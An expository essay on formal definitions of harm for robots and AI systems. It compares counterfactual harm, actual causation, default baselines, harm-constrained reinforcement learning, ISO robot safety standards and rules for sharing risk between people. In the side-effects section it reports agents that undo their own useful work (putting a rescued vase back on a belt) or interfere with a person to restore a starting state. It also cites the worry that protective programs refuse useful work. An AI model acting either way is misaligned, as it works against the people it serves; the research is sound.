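Harm aversion differs from ordinary caution. In one published example, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by anything up to 20, cancel it and return her $80, or make a trade that adds exactly $10 to whatever the return turns out to be. An assistant that maximises expected return multiplies the investment by 20, so a loss of $100 becomes a loss of $2,000. One that penalises variance never makes the $10 trade, whatever the size of the penalty, and may cancel the investment to eliminate the variance. An assistant that penalises harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, never reduces Alice's expected return, and it makes the trade if its harm aversion is high enough.

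Richens and colleagues also prove that no objective that scores only combinations of action, circumstances and outcome can reliably replace h. Nearly all machine learning uses objectives of this type, including reward models trained on human feedback. An action is needlessly harmful if some other action does at least as well on average and causes less expected harm. They show that for every such objective, some change in how outcomes depend on actions makes a policy with the best possible score needlessly harmful, even if the policy is retrained after the change. The theorem requires at least two alternatives to the default, and a person who cares about the outcome and not only about which action the robot takes. A policy that maximises V with any positive λ is never needlessly harmful.

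The theorem shows that a damaging change exists, but not how likely a robot is to meet one. It is still a reason to distrust a penalty tuned in one set of homes and carried over to others. The proposed replacement, h, is also demanding, because computing it requires a causal model of the situation. Richens and colleagues assume for most of the paper that this model is known.

### Causation and a default utility

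The formula gives an odd answer when something else would have caused the same injury. Suppose the robot spills coffee on the visitor during the detour, but if it had stood still, the user would have come past a minute later and spilled coffee on her anyway. By the formula, the robot did her no harm because she is no worse off than under the default, though she may think it did.

Philosophers call this preemption. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, treat it as a reason to give up the simple comparison. They also object to measuring harm against a default action. A doctor who follows the guidelines may prescribe a drug that sets off a rare and severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the harm is zero by definition, because the doctor took the default.

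Their own definition combines two ideas. One is actual causation, which Halpern and others developed for problems like preemption. The ordinary "but-for" test changes the action and checks whether the outcome changes. Actual causation lets the tester hold some other facts at their actual values while making that change. In the coffee case, the user didn't actually spill anything. If that fact is held fixed, removing the robot's spill leaves the visitor unhurt, so the robot's spill caused the scald.

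The other idea is a default utility d, a level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harm. An action harms a person if two conditions hold:

- H1: her well-being in the actual outcome is below d.
- H2: there is an alternative action such that taking the actual action instead of the alternative caused the actual outcome instead of a better one.

Strict harm requires a third:

- H3: the actual outcome is no better for her than the one that the alternative would really have led to, with nothing frozen.

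Condition H1 separates doing harm from failing to do good. In one of the paper's examples, a diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. The causal structure is the same in both places, and only the default d differs.

H3 matters in the main example. A self-driving car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds. Alerting the driver, Bob, seems useless because he is allowed 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence and Bob is mildly injured. This outcome scores 0.5, no injury scores 1, a crash into the stationary car scores 0, and d is set at 1. If doing nothing is the default action, the car did Bob no harm, because he would have been worse off had it done nothing. On the rival definition, H1 holds because 0.5 is below 1. H2 also holds, because Bob is unhurt if we remove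 the swerve while holding fixed the fact that his car didn't hit the stationary one. But H3 fails, because doing nothing would actually have led to a score of 0. The car therefore harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified.

Bob thinks he could have steered around the obstacle if the car had warned him. If he is right, warning him is a third possible action with a score of 1, and the swerve strictly harmed him. The verdict therefore depends on which actions the modeller lists as available. Beckers and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it shows exactly what Bob and the manufacturer disagree about, but it also means that anyone writing a specification has to defend the list of actions as a further assumption.

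To measure the amount of harm, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, use

max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)},

where u(o) is the person's well-being in the actual outcome and u(o′) her well-being in the better one from H2. If several alternatives satisfy H2, the largest value counts. For Bob the harm is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

The expanded 2026 version of that paper also shows that changing d alone can reverse which of two treatments is less harmful. A patient can take a drug that keeps her stable, which is worth 0.5, or have an operation that either cures her, worth 1, or with a small probability p kills her, worth 0. If d is full health, the drug does harm of 0.5 and the operation an expected harm of p, so the operation is less harmful. If the patient has got used to the drug and d is 0.5, the drug does no harm and the operation an expected harm of 0.5p, so the drug is less harmful.

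### Two treatments compared

Both groups apply their definitions to the same medical case. Half the patients with a certain disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom die of the disease. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment 80% of patients survive, but doctors prefer Treatment 1.

Richens and colleagues measure harm against a default of no treatment. Treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have survived without it, so it harms 0% of patients. Treatment 2 kills 20%, and half of those would have survived untreated, so it harms 10%.

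Beckers and colleagues arrive at 16% and 20%. They assume that the effects of the two treatments and of no treatment are independent of one another, and they set d at the well-being of a cured patient. Changing one thing at a time shows where the difference comes from:

| Test for harm | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test, compared with no treatment only | 0% | 10% |
| But-for test, compared with every alternative | 16% | 16% |
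| Actual causation, compared with every alternative | 16% | 20% |

The first and last rows are the published figures, and the middle row follows from the same assumptions. Once Treatment 2 counts as an alternative to Treatment 1, Treatment 1 harms the patients who die under it but would have survived Treatment 2, which is 20% × 80% = 16% of patients. Treatment 2 also harms 16% by this test, because 20% of patients die under it, but 4% of all patients would have died whatever the doctor did.

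Actual causation adds that 4% to Treatment 2's total because the treatment killed these patients before the disease could. The corresponding 4% under Treatment 1 died of the disease, which the treatment neither stopped nor hastened, and they would still have died under a different treatment, whichever facts are held fixed. So on the second account the doctors' preference for Treatment 1 depends entirely on preemption. Comparing all the alternatives with the but-for test would make the two treatments equally harmful.

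Beckers and colleagues' main objection to the first row is that it implies a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. They argue that, with no treatment as the default, leaving patients untreated would be preferable to Treatment 2, although 30% more of them would die. This is true if the doctor only minimises harm. But Richens and colleagues maximise V, and if survival counts as 1, Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ against 0.5 for no treatment, so the objection applies only when λ is above 3. Such a value isn't extreme. Richens and colleagues try 10 and 100 in their own study of drug doses, and they consider a large λ appropriate for medicine.

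Richens and colleagues object in turn that the rival definition sometimes attributes harm to harmless actions. The 16% for Treatment 1 is at least surprising, since it means that a doctor harms patients by withholding a treatment that saves no more people. They also object that the definition is too hard to compute for anything but small models, and that it can't handle their drug study, in which the dose varies continuously. The 2026 version of *Quantifying Harm* proves that the computation is probably exponential in the number of variables in the worst case, but expects that practical models will usually be small. That seems right for a hospital choosing among three treatments, but the objection is serious for a robot arm, which chooses movements in a continuous space many times a second.

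### Why rates don't reveal harm

Counting harm by either definition requires knowing what would have happened to the same person on the same occasion under a different action. No experiment can show this, because the robot can't both take the detour past the visitor at three o'clock and stand still at that time. Repeated trials give the rate of scalds under each policy but don't show whether the same deliveries would go wrong under both.

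The rates do give bounds. If p is the rate of scalds under the policy and q the rate under the baseline, the rate H of scalds that the baseline would have avoided satisfies

max(0, p − q) ≤ H ≤ min(p, 1 − q).

Suppose that standing still is the baseline. The visitor suffers 4 scalds per 10,000 deliveries whether the robot takes the detour or stands still. If the same four deliveries scald her in both cases, perhaps because she steps back without looking and collides with whoever is carrying the cup, the harm to her is 0. If they are four different deliveries, the harm is 4, and the robot also spares her 4 scalds that the user would have caused. On the direct route she suffers 12 scalds, of which at most 4 would have happened anyway, so the harm is between 8 and 12.

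This uncertainty can leave open which policy is best. If we consider only the user, count each scald as a loss of 1 and set λ to 10, standing still scores −40 per 10,000 deliveries, with no harm penalty because it is the baseline. The direct route scores −8 − 10H, where H is the number of its 8 scalds that standing still would have avoided. The direct route is better only if H is below 3.2, and no number of test deliveries will determine whether it is. If H is 8, a harm-averse robot stands still and leaves the user to scald herself five times as often as the direct route would scald her.

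Statisticians disagree about whether such a hidden quantity should influence decisions at all. The 2026 version of *Quantifying Harm* reviews their dispute over individualised medicine. Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn defend the standard rule, which is to treat a patient if and only if the treatment raises the average chance of recovery for patients like her. Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud agree, and extend the rule to outcomes other than life and death. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl want doctors to give a death that the treatment causes more weight than a life that it saves. Beckers and colleagues express this as treating only if

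P(benefit) > (1 + λ) · P(harm).

The average effect of a treatment equals P(benefit) − P(harm), so the standard rule is the special case where λ = 0. With any larger λ, the doctor needs to know P(harm) separately, and a trial gives only bounds on it.

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, add a second complaint, which is that comparing treatments by the harm they do can lead in a circle. They invent three ways of dealing with latent tuberculosis and rank the possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects):

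| Treatment | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | Death (1), one sixth of patients | Latent tuberculosis (4), five sixths |
| Strong antibiotics | Infection that resists strong drugs (2), half | Cure with side effects (5), half |
| Weak antibiotics | Infection that resists weak drugs (3), five sixths | Cure without side effects (6), one sixth |

Strong antibiotics leave at least half of the patients better off than no treatment would, and at most half worse off. The same holds for weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. A doctor who switches whenever benefit is at least as likely as harm would therefore move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. But weak antibiotics leave at least two thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would, so the doctor would then return to no treatment. If the ranks serve as measures of well-being, all three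 options have the same average, 3.5. Sawant and Stensrud conclude that comparing averages, which can't produce such a cycle, is better.

The doctor's rule produces a circle only because it counts how many patients are worse off, ignoring by how much, and changes the baseline at every step. Richens and colleagues do neither. With one fixed default, V gives each treatment a single number, so it can't rank three options in a circle. Koch and Imai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, defend the approach more generally. They let a person's preferences range over what happens together with what would have happened under the alternatives, and show that expected utility defined this way satisfies the standard axioms of rational choice, including transitivity.

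The example still shows why companies that maintain robots need to compare software updates with a fixed baseline. If a company compares each update only with the previous release, and accepts it whenever at least as many people gain as lose, a series of approved updates could leave most users worse off than they were under the first policy.

Coherent preferences also don't guarantee that harm can be measured. Koch and Imai link exact estimation from data to an additive utility, in which each possible outcome contributes separately. A penalty for scalds that the baseline would have avoided isn't additive, because it depends on two outcomes at once. A single figure for H therefore requires a further assumption about how the two outcomes are related.

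### Harm as a training constraint

A simulator can satisfy that assumption because its programmers control the randomness. They can restart the simulation from any moment and replay the same random disturbances with a different policy. *Do No Harm* (Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker, 2024) uses this method to train simulated vehicles.

A common method of training with constraints raises the penalty for violations until the violations stop. If some runs begin in states where a crash is already inevitable, the penalty rises without limit and learning becomes unstable. Starting every vehicle at rest in the middle of the road avoids such states, but then the policy gets little practice near the boundary of the viability kernel, the set of states from which it can still avoid a violation.

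Vaskov and colleagues penalise only violations that a default policy would have avoided or made less severe. The default is to brake as hard as possible. Let G_π(s) be the worst violation that follows from state s under the learned policy, and G_μ(s) the worst one if the default takes over at s. The harm at s is, in simplified form,

H(s) = E[ max{0, G_π(s) − max{0, G_μ(s)}} ],

and the constraint requires it to be zero at every state that the vehicle visits. The inner maximum means that if braking would have kept the vehicle well clear of a wall, the learned policy doesn't have to stay equally far away. It only has to avoid hitting the wall. Checking every state also closes a loophole. A policy can't excuse a crash by first driving into a position where braking no longer helps, because braking would have helped a few states earlier.

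During training, the program copies each visited state, runs the braking policy from it for four or five steps with the same disturbances, and estimates the rest. Vaskov and colleagues tested the result on a rover following a U-shaped corridor with uncertain grip and on a truck parking its trailer. They compared ten versions of the constraint, each on 20,000 starting positions. In the table, "success" is how often the vehicle reached its goal safely from positions where braking would have prevented a violation, and "harm" is how often it did worse than braking would have.

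| Constraint | Rover: success | Rover: harm | Truck: success | Truck: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of counterfactual harm | 96% | 5% | 93% | 11% |
| Probability of counterfactual harm | 99% | 2% | 93% | 17% |
| Earlier method (Direct Behavior Specification) | 95% | 6% | 90% | 18% |
| Earlier method (Instantaneous Constrained RL) | 93% | 9% | 89% | 20% |

Counterfactual constraints did best on both tasks. Limiting the amount of harm worked best for the truck and limiting its probability worked best for the rover, but each gave only average results on the other task. Vaskov and colleagues attribute the truck's result to the severity of impact, which its constraint included. When a collision is inevitable, the policy can avoid doing harm only by braking exactly as hard as possible, an action the training method rarely samples. The advantage of counterfactual constraints is also smaller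 than it appears in the table. The best of the six versions without a state-by-state comparison had harm rates of 4% for the rover and 16% for the truck.

The constraint required zero harm, so a rate of 11% is far from satisfying it. The scenes contained no people, and a person may react differently to a robot that brakes, which makes "the same disturbances" hard to define. Braking, the default, was also far from optimal, since in 6% to 9% of the truck's runs the learned policies avoided a violation that braking would not have prevented. A policy that failed to avoid those violations would still be counted as harmless in those runs, because the comparison does not count any crash that braking would also have led to. Stopping as hard as possible would also be a poor standard of safety for a robot holding a full cup of coffee.

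Vaskov and colleagues considered measuring harm against a default utility but chose a default policy instead. They argue that in a moving system, someone would have to derive the default utility by analysing the whole range of states and actions, whereas a default policy can simply be run. They add that comparing every alternative may become necessary when several policies or agents are involved.

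Robots that learn from recorded data can't replay the disturbances. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, address this case, with patients as their example. Their harm rate is the probability that a person in a given state does worse under the chosen action than under a reference action, and training subtracts β times this rate from the reward. To estimate it, they assume that the outcomes under the two actions have a particular joint distribution with correlation ρ. In the simplest version, the harm rate is

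Φ( (r′ − r) / σ ), with σ² = s² + s′² − 2ρss′.

Here r and r′ are the means of the outcomes under the chosen and reference actions, s and s′ are their standard deviations, ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The data determine everything except ρ. Suppose the chosen action is better by 1 on average and both standard deviations are 1. It then harms 24% of people if ρ is 0 and about 1% if ρ is 0.9, and the data look the same in both cases.

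Li and colleagues recommend trying several values of ρ, and do so on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, with four combinations of drugs. A policy trained without regard to harm had an average outcome of 6.06 and an estimated harm rate of 27%. With β at 7, the harm rate fell to between 6.5% and 7.7%, depending on ρ, and the average outcome fell to between 4.9 and 5.1. That is a large reduction in harm, but the 16% to 19% drop in the average outcome is considerable.

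In the check on ρ, the reported harm rates of the comparison policies are identical for every ρ, although the formula implies they should vary. The evaluation probably used one fixed value, with ρ varied only during training. In that case, the experiment shows that the trained policy doesn't depend much on ρ, but not how much harm the policy does if the assumed value is wrong. The method also compares immediate outcomes one step at a time, so it would miss a delayed harm such as the fire from an unattended pot of oil.

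### Starting state, inaction and stepwise inaction

All of these methods need someone to choose the default. Researchers who study side effects, the unintended changes a robot makes while doing its task, have compared several general candidates. The simplest is the state of the world when the robot receives its command. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, used it to define two kinds of rule for programs that plan their actions in advance. A "dont-disturb" rule forbids the program to make a listed condition false if it was true at the start, and takes priority over human orders. A "restore" rule allows a temporary change as long as the program undoes it before finishing, but human orders override this rule. Neither rule requires the program to fix problems that existed at the start, such as an unprotected file.

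Weld and Etzioni assume that nothing changes unless the program changes it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, show what happens without that assumption. They subtract a penalty from the task reward at every step,

r(s_t, a_t) − β · D(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1}),

where D measures how far the current state is from a baseline state s′. In one of their small simulated worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. Once the person has eaten it, the starting state is out of reach for good. An agent with the starting state as its baseline therefore takes the sushi off the belt. A household robot built this way might try to stop the visitor from finishing her biscuit.

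With inaction as the baseline, s′ is the state the world would now be in if the robot had done nothing since the start. The person eats the sushi in that case too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But in a second environment, the agent's task is to rescue a vase from the belt before it falls and breaks. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation, and the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. The coffee robot would have a similar incentive if the penalty covered people's injuries, because the user would have scalded herself without the robot, and an unscalded user would therefore be a deviation.

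Stepwise inaction removes this incentive by comparing each action only with doing nothing at that one step. The agent is penalized once, when it takes the vase off the belt, and gains nothing by putting it back. To catch delayed effects, the program also simulates what would follow the action and what would follow inaction, assuming in both cases that the agent does nothing afterward. The agent is then penalized as soon as it puts an intact vase on the belt, because the vase breaks two steps later in the simulation.

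This solution has its own drawback. When a robot lights a burner under a pot of oil, the forecast is simulated with the robot doing nothing afterwards, so it includes a fire. The robot is penalised for the fire even if it was always going to turn the burner off. If the penalty covers changes in either direction, the robot is penalised again for turning the burner off, since doing nothing at that step would have led to a fire. Krakovna and colleagues don't claim to have a complete solution, and they describe avoiding the failures in their test worlds as a bare minimum.

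These baselines also measure changes in the world rather than losses to a person. One version of D is the average reduction in the number of states the agent can still reach, so breaking a hundred vases is worse than breaking one. Under this measure, a broken vase differs from a broken wrist only in how many states each rules out. The measure is useful where nobody has listed what matters, but it can't replace a list of harms to people.

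### When standing still is a choice

If harm is measured against what would happen if the robot did nothing, no omission can count as harm, though this baseline is appealing because it seems to describe the world without the robot. The coffee robot could watch the user scald herself 40 times without, by this measure, harming her. Asimov's First Law, which Weld and Etzioni took as their starting point, forbids a robot both to injure people and to let them come to harm "through inaction".

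Under the definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, omissions can be causes. If d is the well-being of an unhurt user, standing still harmed her in at least 32 of the 40 deliveries in which she scalds herself, because in those the direct route would have prevented the scald. This fits her request for coffee, which the robot could have brought. Without limits, though, the same reasoning makes a robot vacuum cleaner responsible for every fall it could have prevented by blocking the stairs. Only the list of available actions and the level of d restrict this reasoning.

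Weld and Etzioni considered making their programs prevent people from harming themselves, but foresaw practical problems. A program that has no information about what people are trying to do may work against them, for instance by tidying up while they are still busy. It may also refuse useful work to keep looking for dangers it might prevent. Weld and Etzioni also guessed that people would find this kind of protection extremely annoying.

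A default policy can single out a middle course if it describes what the robot ought to do rather than what would happen without the robot. Richens and colleagues mention this possibility for medical negligence, where the natural comparison is with standard clinical practice. Suppose the accepted careful way for the coffee robot to deliver coffee is to take the detour. The table gives the bounds on harm per 10,000 deliveries under each baseline.

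| Policy | User's harm, against standing still | Visitor's harm, against standing still | User's harm, against the detour | Visitor's harm, against the detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot stands still | 0 | 0 | 20 to 40 | 0 to 4 |
| Direct route | 0 to 8 | 8 to 12 | 0 to 8 | 8 to 12 |
| Detour | 0 to 20 | 0 to 4 | 0 | 0 |

Any policy gets a perfect score when it serves as the default. A manufacturer that chose its own current product as the default would find that the product harms nobody, just as the doctor with the allergic patient did. The default therefore can't come from the policy under test. It could instead be the conduct of a careful human assistant, and the specification's writer has to choose it before seeing the results. The specification also needs a cap on the total number of scalds, because even a careful default can be too dangerous.

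The user and the visitor may need different baselines. The user asked for help, so she can reasonably compare the robot with a competent assistant, and by that comparison a robot that stands still falls short. The visitor didn't ask for help, so the natural comparison for her is the same afternoon without a robot in the room. Against that baseline, the direct route harms her in at least 8 out of 10,000 deliveries, regardless of how many scalds it prevents for the user.

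## Whose harm counts and how it is added up

Comparing the user with one baseline and the visitor with another assumes that both of them count. If the specification counts only harm to the user, the direct route is safest, with 8 scalds against 20 for the detour. If it counts only harm to the visitor, the detour and standing still are equally safe, with 4 scalds each, even though the user scalds herself 40 times when the robot stands still.

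### Who can be left out

The table lists eight parties that a writer might include in a specification. For each, it gives an example of harm that a policy could cause without violating a specification that omits that party.

| Party left out | What the policy could do |
|---|---|
| User | Stand still while she scalds herself |
| Owner, such as a care home or the daughter who bought the robot | Flood the kitchen, as long as nobody slips |
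| Trained worker, such as a carer or repair technician | Move the arm while the technician has the cover off |
| Visitor | Swing the cup past her by whatever route suits the user |
| Child | Put the cup down at the edge of a low table |
| Patient who can't move or follow a warning | Rely on people to get out of the way |
| Remote operator, who takes over when the robot is stuck | Hand over control one second before a collision |
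| People affected later | Leave spilled coffee on the floor for whoever comes next |

A remote operator is easy to overlook because she isn't in the room with the robot. She may have to watch an accident she had no time to prevent and then take the blame for it, and force sensors can't detect that kind of harm.

Some people belong to several of these parties, and some parties want opposite things. For example, a daughter may buy a robot to keep her mother safely in a chair, while the mother would rather get up. The writer also needs a limit for each party included and evidence about how its members get hurt.

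### The people for whom ISO writes its standards

Safety standards already specify whose harm they cover. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), or ISO 10218-2, covers industrial robots in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, where the people allowed near the robot "are working adults". It doesn't apply to household products, healthcare or service robots that the public can approach, so it deliberately leaves out visitors and children. This is sensible in a factory, where the employer can control who enters, but nobody has that control in a home. This is a further reason not to apply contact limits based on tests with healthy adults to robots in homes.

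Robots outside industry come under ISO 13482. The published edition, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), also covers pets and property where appropriate. The draft of its replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), extends to service robots in personal and professional use, but its scope statement mentions only human safety. The draft excludes robots that are medical devices, so whether it protects a patient depends on how her robot is classified.

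That draft borrows data from other machine standards, including one on how fast parts of the body approach a machine. According to a footnote, readers should consider whether such figures suit the intended users, "especially for elderly people and children". This implies that the figures may not fit the people most likely to be at home with the robot, and it leaves the manufacturer to deal with the consequences.

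Most humanoids are self-balancing robots. Cutting the power stops an ordinary robot arm, but it can make a two-legged robot fall on someone. ISO is writing a standard for self-balancing robots in industry, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. According to the proposal for it, published by BSI, the British standards organisation, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of moving around and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial sites. The new standard is again limited to workplaces without the public and refers readers to ISO 13482 for homes, so it doesn't cover a toddler beside a humanoid.

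| Standard | Robots | People it has in view | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-2 | Industrial robots | Working adults | Published in 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots in homes and businesses | Anyone nearby | 2014 edition in force, final draft of the new one awaiting approval |
| ISO 25785-1 | Self-balancing industrial robots | People at sites that exclude or restrict the public | Committee draft |

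ISO registered the final draft of the new ISO 13482 in July 2025 but had still not published the standard eleven months later. According to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026), more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working to publish ISO 25785-1 in about May 2028. A working group is also drafting ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, which sets out requirements common to industrial and service robots. Its summary describes service robots as usable by people of "any age or ability".

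In *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (IEEE Spectrum, 2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, discusses the consequences for the new ISO 13482. A committee that defines safe behaviour has to decide whose way of walking counts as normal and whose idea of acceptable risk applies. Lee regards these as unavoidable value judgments, whether the committee makes them openly or tacitly. Elderly residents, children, visitors and pets are ordinary in a home, so a robot that is safe only among healthy adults in standard rooms isn't really a domestic robot.

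Lee also argues that the people most affected, especially older adults, have no systematic representation in the working groups. The limited evidence available on other committees is consistent with this. ISO lists employees, for example through trade unions, among the groups that had the chance to help draft ISO 10218-2, but frail people who live alone have no union to represent them. A participant in a separate humanoid working group at the engineering association IEEE told The Robot Report that the group's members ranged from industry leaders to academics and regulators, but did not mention users or carers. Passers-by are represented even less. *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* (Salvini, Paez Granados and Billard, 2021) identified gaps in the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 and called for a new standard for robots in public spaces.

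Giving the people affected seats on a committee wouldn't settle how to weigh one person's scalds against another's, but it would make it harder to choose a weighting without noticing.

### Adding up two people's scalds

A specification that counts harm to both the user and the visitor needs a rule for combining the two. The table applies five such rules to scalds per 10,000 deliveries. "Without the robot" means the user fetches the coffee herself, as she does when the robot stands still.

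| Rule | Stands still | Direct route | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest total | 44 | 20 | 24 | Direct route |
| Smallest total, with the visitor's scalds counted twice | 48 | 32 | 28 | Detour |
| Lowest risk for the person most at risk | 40 | 12 | 20 | Direct route |
| Smallest difference between the two people | 36 | 4 | 16 | Direct route |
| Nobody worse off than without the robot, then smallest total | allowed | ruled out | allowed | Detour |

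If each of the visitor's scalds counts w times as much as one of the user's, the direct route scores 8 + 12w and the detour 20 + 4w, so the detour is better when w is above 1.5. One could argue for such a weight because the visitor didn't ask for coffee and gains nothing from the delivery.

Protecting the person most at risk puts the visitor in more danger here, even though it sounds like a way to protect bystanders. The user is in more danger than the visitor under every policy except the direct route, so the rule sends the robot past the visitor to reduce the risk to the user.

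Equality alone is a poor guide. A clumsy policy that scalds each of them 15 times would have a difference of 0 and so rank above the direct route, even though the direct route is better for both.

The rule that nobody may be worse off excludes the direct route because that route raises the visitor's scalds from 4 to 12. The rule is the easiest of the five to justify to a bystander. But it compares only rates, which can stay the same even when different deliveries go wrong. It also becomes very strict as the list of parties grows. A robot that fetches parcels slightly increases the risk to neighbours on the stairs, so the rule would forbid it from fetching them unless small increases were allowed.

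It also matters whether risk is limited per person or per delivery. The table treats "the visitor" as one person. If 50 different visitors share the 10,000 deliveries equally, each suffers an average of 0.24 scalds on the direct route, while the user still suffers 8. The plain sum stays at 20, but the highest individual risk drops from 12 to 8. Spreading the danger over many strangers therefore makes a limit per person easier to meet, but not a limit per delivery.

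### Objections to plain expected harm

The usual method is to add up everyone's expected harm. Beckers and colleagues reject this as a complete answer in the 2026 version of *Quantifying Harm*, partly on grounds of fairness. Suppose two policies each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000. One harms people at random, and the other harms only members of an identifiable group, such as poor African-Americans. The totals are equal, but few people would find the policies equally acceptable. People also object more to a policy that is certain to harm one known person than to one that gives each of n people a 1/n chance of the same harm.

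Beckers and colleagues' other reason concerns small probabilities. In their example, a driverless car kills its passenger on one trip in a million at the speed limit and one in two million at 80% of it. A quick, safe trip is worth 1, a slower one 0.9 and death −1,000,000. Driving at the limit adds about 0.5 in expected harm, while driving slowly adds only 0.1, so a car that minimises expected harm drives slowly. Most people nevertheless drive at the limit and, in the example, want a car that does the same even after hearing the numbers. Beckers and colleagues propose replacing each probability p with a weight w(p). If w is 0 for very small probabilities, the car drives at the limit, as people prefer.

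That may describe how people react, but it's a doubtful basis for a safety specification. The direct route scalds the visitor in 0.12% of deliveries. She might well treat that risk as zero, but if she is present for 1,000 deliveries, she can expect 1.2 scalds. People can also overestimate a risk. After the attacks of September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and deaths rose significantly. Beckers and colleagues mention this case and accept that a policymaker must weigh how people judge risks against how they should judge them.

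Their proposal for fairness is separate from the weighting. The writer lists in advance the groups that a policy must not harm disproportionately. The total is then

Σ h(a) + α · D,

where h(a) is the expected harm to person a. D is 1 if the average harm in any listed group exceeds the average for everyone by more than β, and 0 otherwise. Both α and β are numbers that the writer chooses. A group can be a single person. In one of their examples, a hospital could kill a healthy passer-by called Billy and save five patients with his organs, and listing Billy as a group of one is a way to block this.

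If each scald in the coffee example counts as one unit, the average is 10 on the direct route, with the visitor 2 above it, and 12 on the detour, with the user 8 above it. If the writer lists both people as groups, the direct route ranks higher whatever the values of α and β, because any β that penalises the direct route also penalises the detour. If the writer lists only visitors, the detour ranks higher whenever β is below 2 and α is above 4. The choice of route therefore depends almost entirely on which groups are listed, and Beckers and colleagues give no procedure for choosing them.

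The average is also easy to manipulate. If the writer adds 98 neighbours who never go near the robot, the average on the direct route falls from 10 to 0.2 and the visitor's excess rises from 2 to 11.8, though nobody's risk has changed. Because the penalty α is fixed, it is the same whether a group is just over the margin or far over it. Beckers and colleagues also point out that when every available policy exceeds the margin for some group, the rule reduces to the plain sum again.

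### Sharing risk on the road

Self-driving cars have to divide risk between people many times a minute. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, combined several of the rules above in one program. At each step it generates a range of possible trajectories and estimates the risk R to each road user that it has detected, by multiplying the probability of a collision by the expected harm. For the harm, they fitted a curve to American crash records:

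H = 1 / (1 + exp(c₀ − c₁·Δv − c_area)).

Δv is the person's change in speed, c_area depends on where the impact occurs, and the crash records determine all the constants. The lighter party undergoes most of the total change in speed, so when a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian undergoes 95% of it.

The program discards any trajectory whose risk exceeds a set maximum, unless nothing else is possible. Among the rest it looks for the lowest cost in risk, comfort and travel time. The cost of risk is

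J = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R.

J_B is the average risk, and J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users. J_M is based on the greatest harm that could happen to anyone, regardless of its probability. J_R is the sum of r·R over all road users, where r is a number between 0 and 1 for how responsible each one is for the danger. A pedestrian who breaks the rules by running into the road gets a higher r, and so counts for less. Motorised road users get a small r however well they drive, because they bring more danger into traffic.

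The responsibility term has a flaw as published. J_B divides the total risk by the number of road users, n, but J_R doesn't. A person with risk R and responsibility r therefore contributes R·(1/n − r) to the sum of these two terms, which is negative when r is above 1/n. With two road users, the two terms together reward the program for putting a person with r = 0.6 in more danger. Geisslinger and colleagues intend the opposite, and dividing J_R by n as well would fix the flaw.

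With this cost, the coffee robot would take the direct route if nobody is held responsible. That route has the lower average (10 against 12) and the smaller difference (4 against 16), and J_M is the same for both routes because all the scalds are equally severe. Only responsibility could change the result. The user brought the robot into the room, so one could treat her like the driver of a heavy vehicle. Discounting her scalds by more than a third has the same effect on the plain sum as weighting the visitor's above 1.5.

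Geisslinger and colleagues tested their ethical program in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios with equal weights. They compared it with a selfish program, which minimises only the risk to its own car, and a standard one, which ignores risk. They left out responsibility because the simulated road users didn't react to the car. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical and selfish programs put the car itself at similar risk, but the ethical one put others at much lower risk, especially pedestrians and cyclists.

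The simulated accidents support this less well. Total harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar under the ethical and selfish programs, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The evidence of a benefit to the most vulnerable group therefore comes mainly from the program's own risk estimates. Because the program was built to minimise those estimates, an improvement in them was to be expected and isn't independent evidence that fewer people would get hurt.

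Their harm model deliberately leaves out age and other personal characteristics, to comply with the requirements of ethics committees. This excludes two different uses of age. Counting an old woman's broken hip for less because she has fewer years left is objectionable. But predicting that a push is more likely to break her hip than a younger person's is a medical judgment, and a model that ignores age underestimates the risk to her. A model can give equal injuries equal weight and still predict that some people are more likely to be injured, which is important for a robot in the home of an unsteady user.

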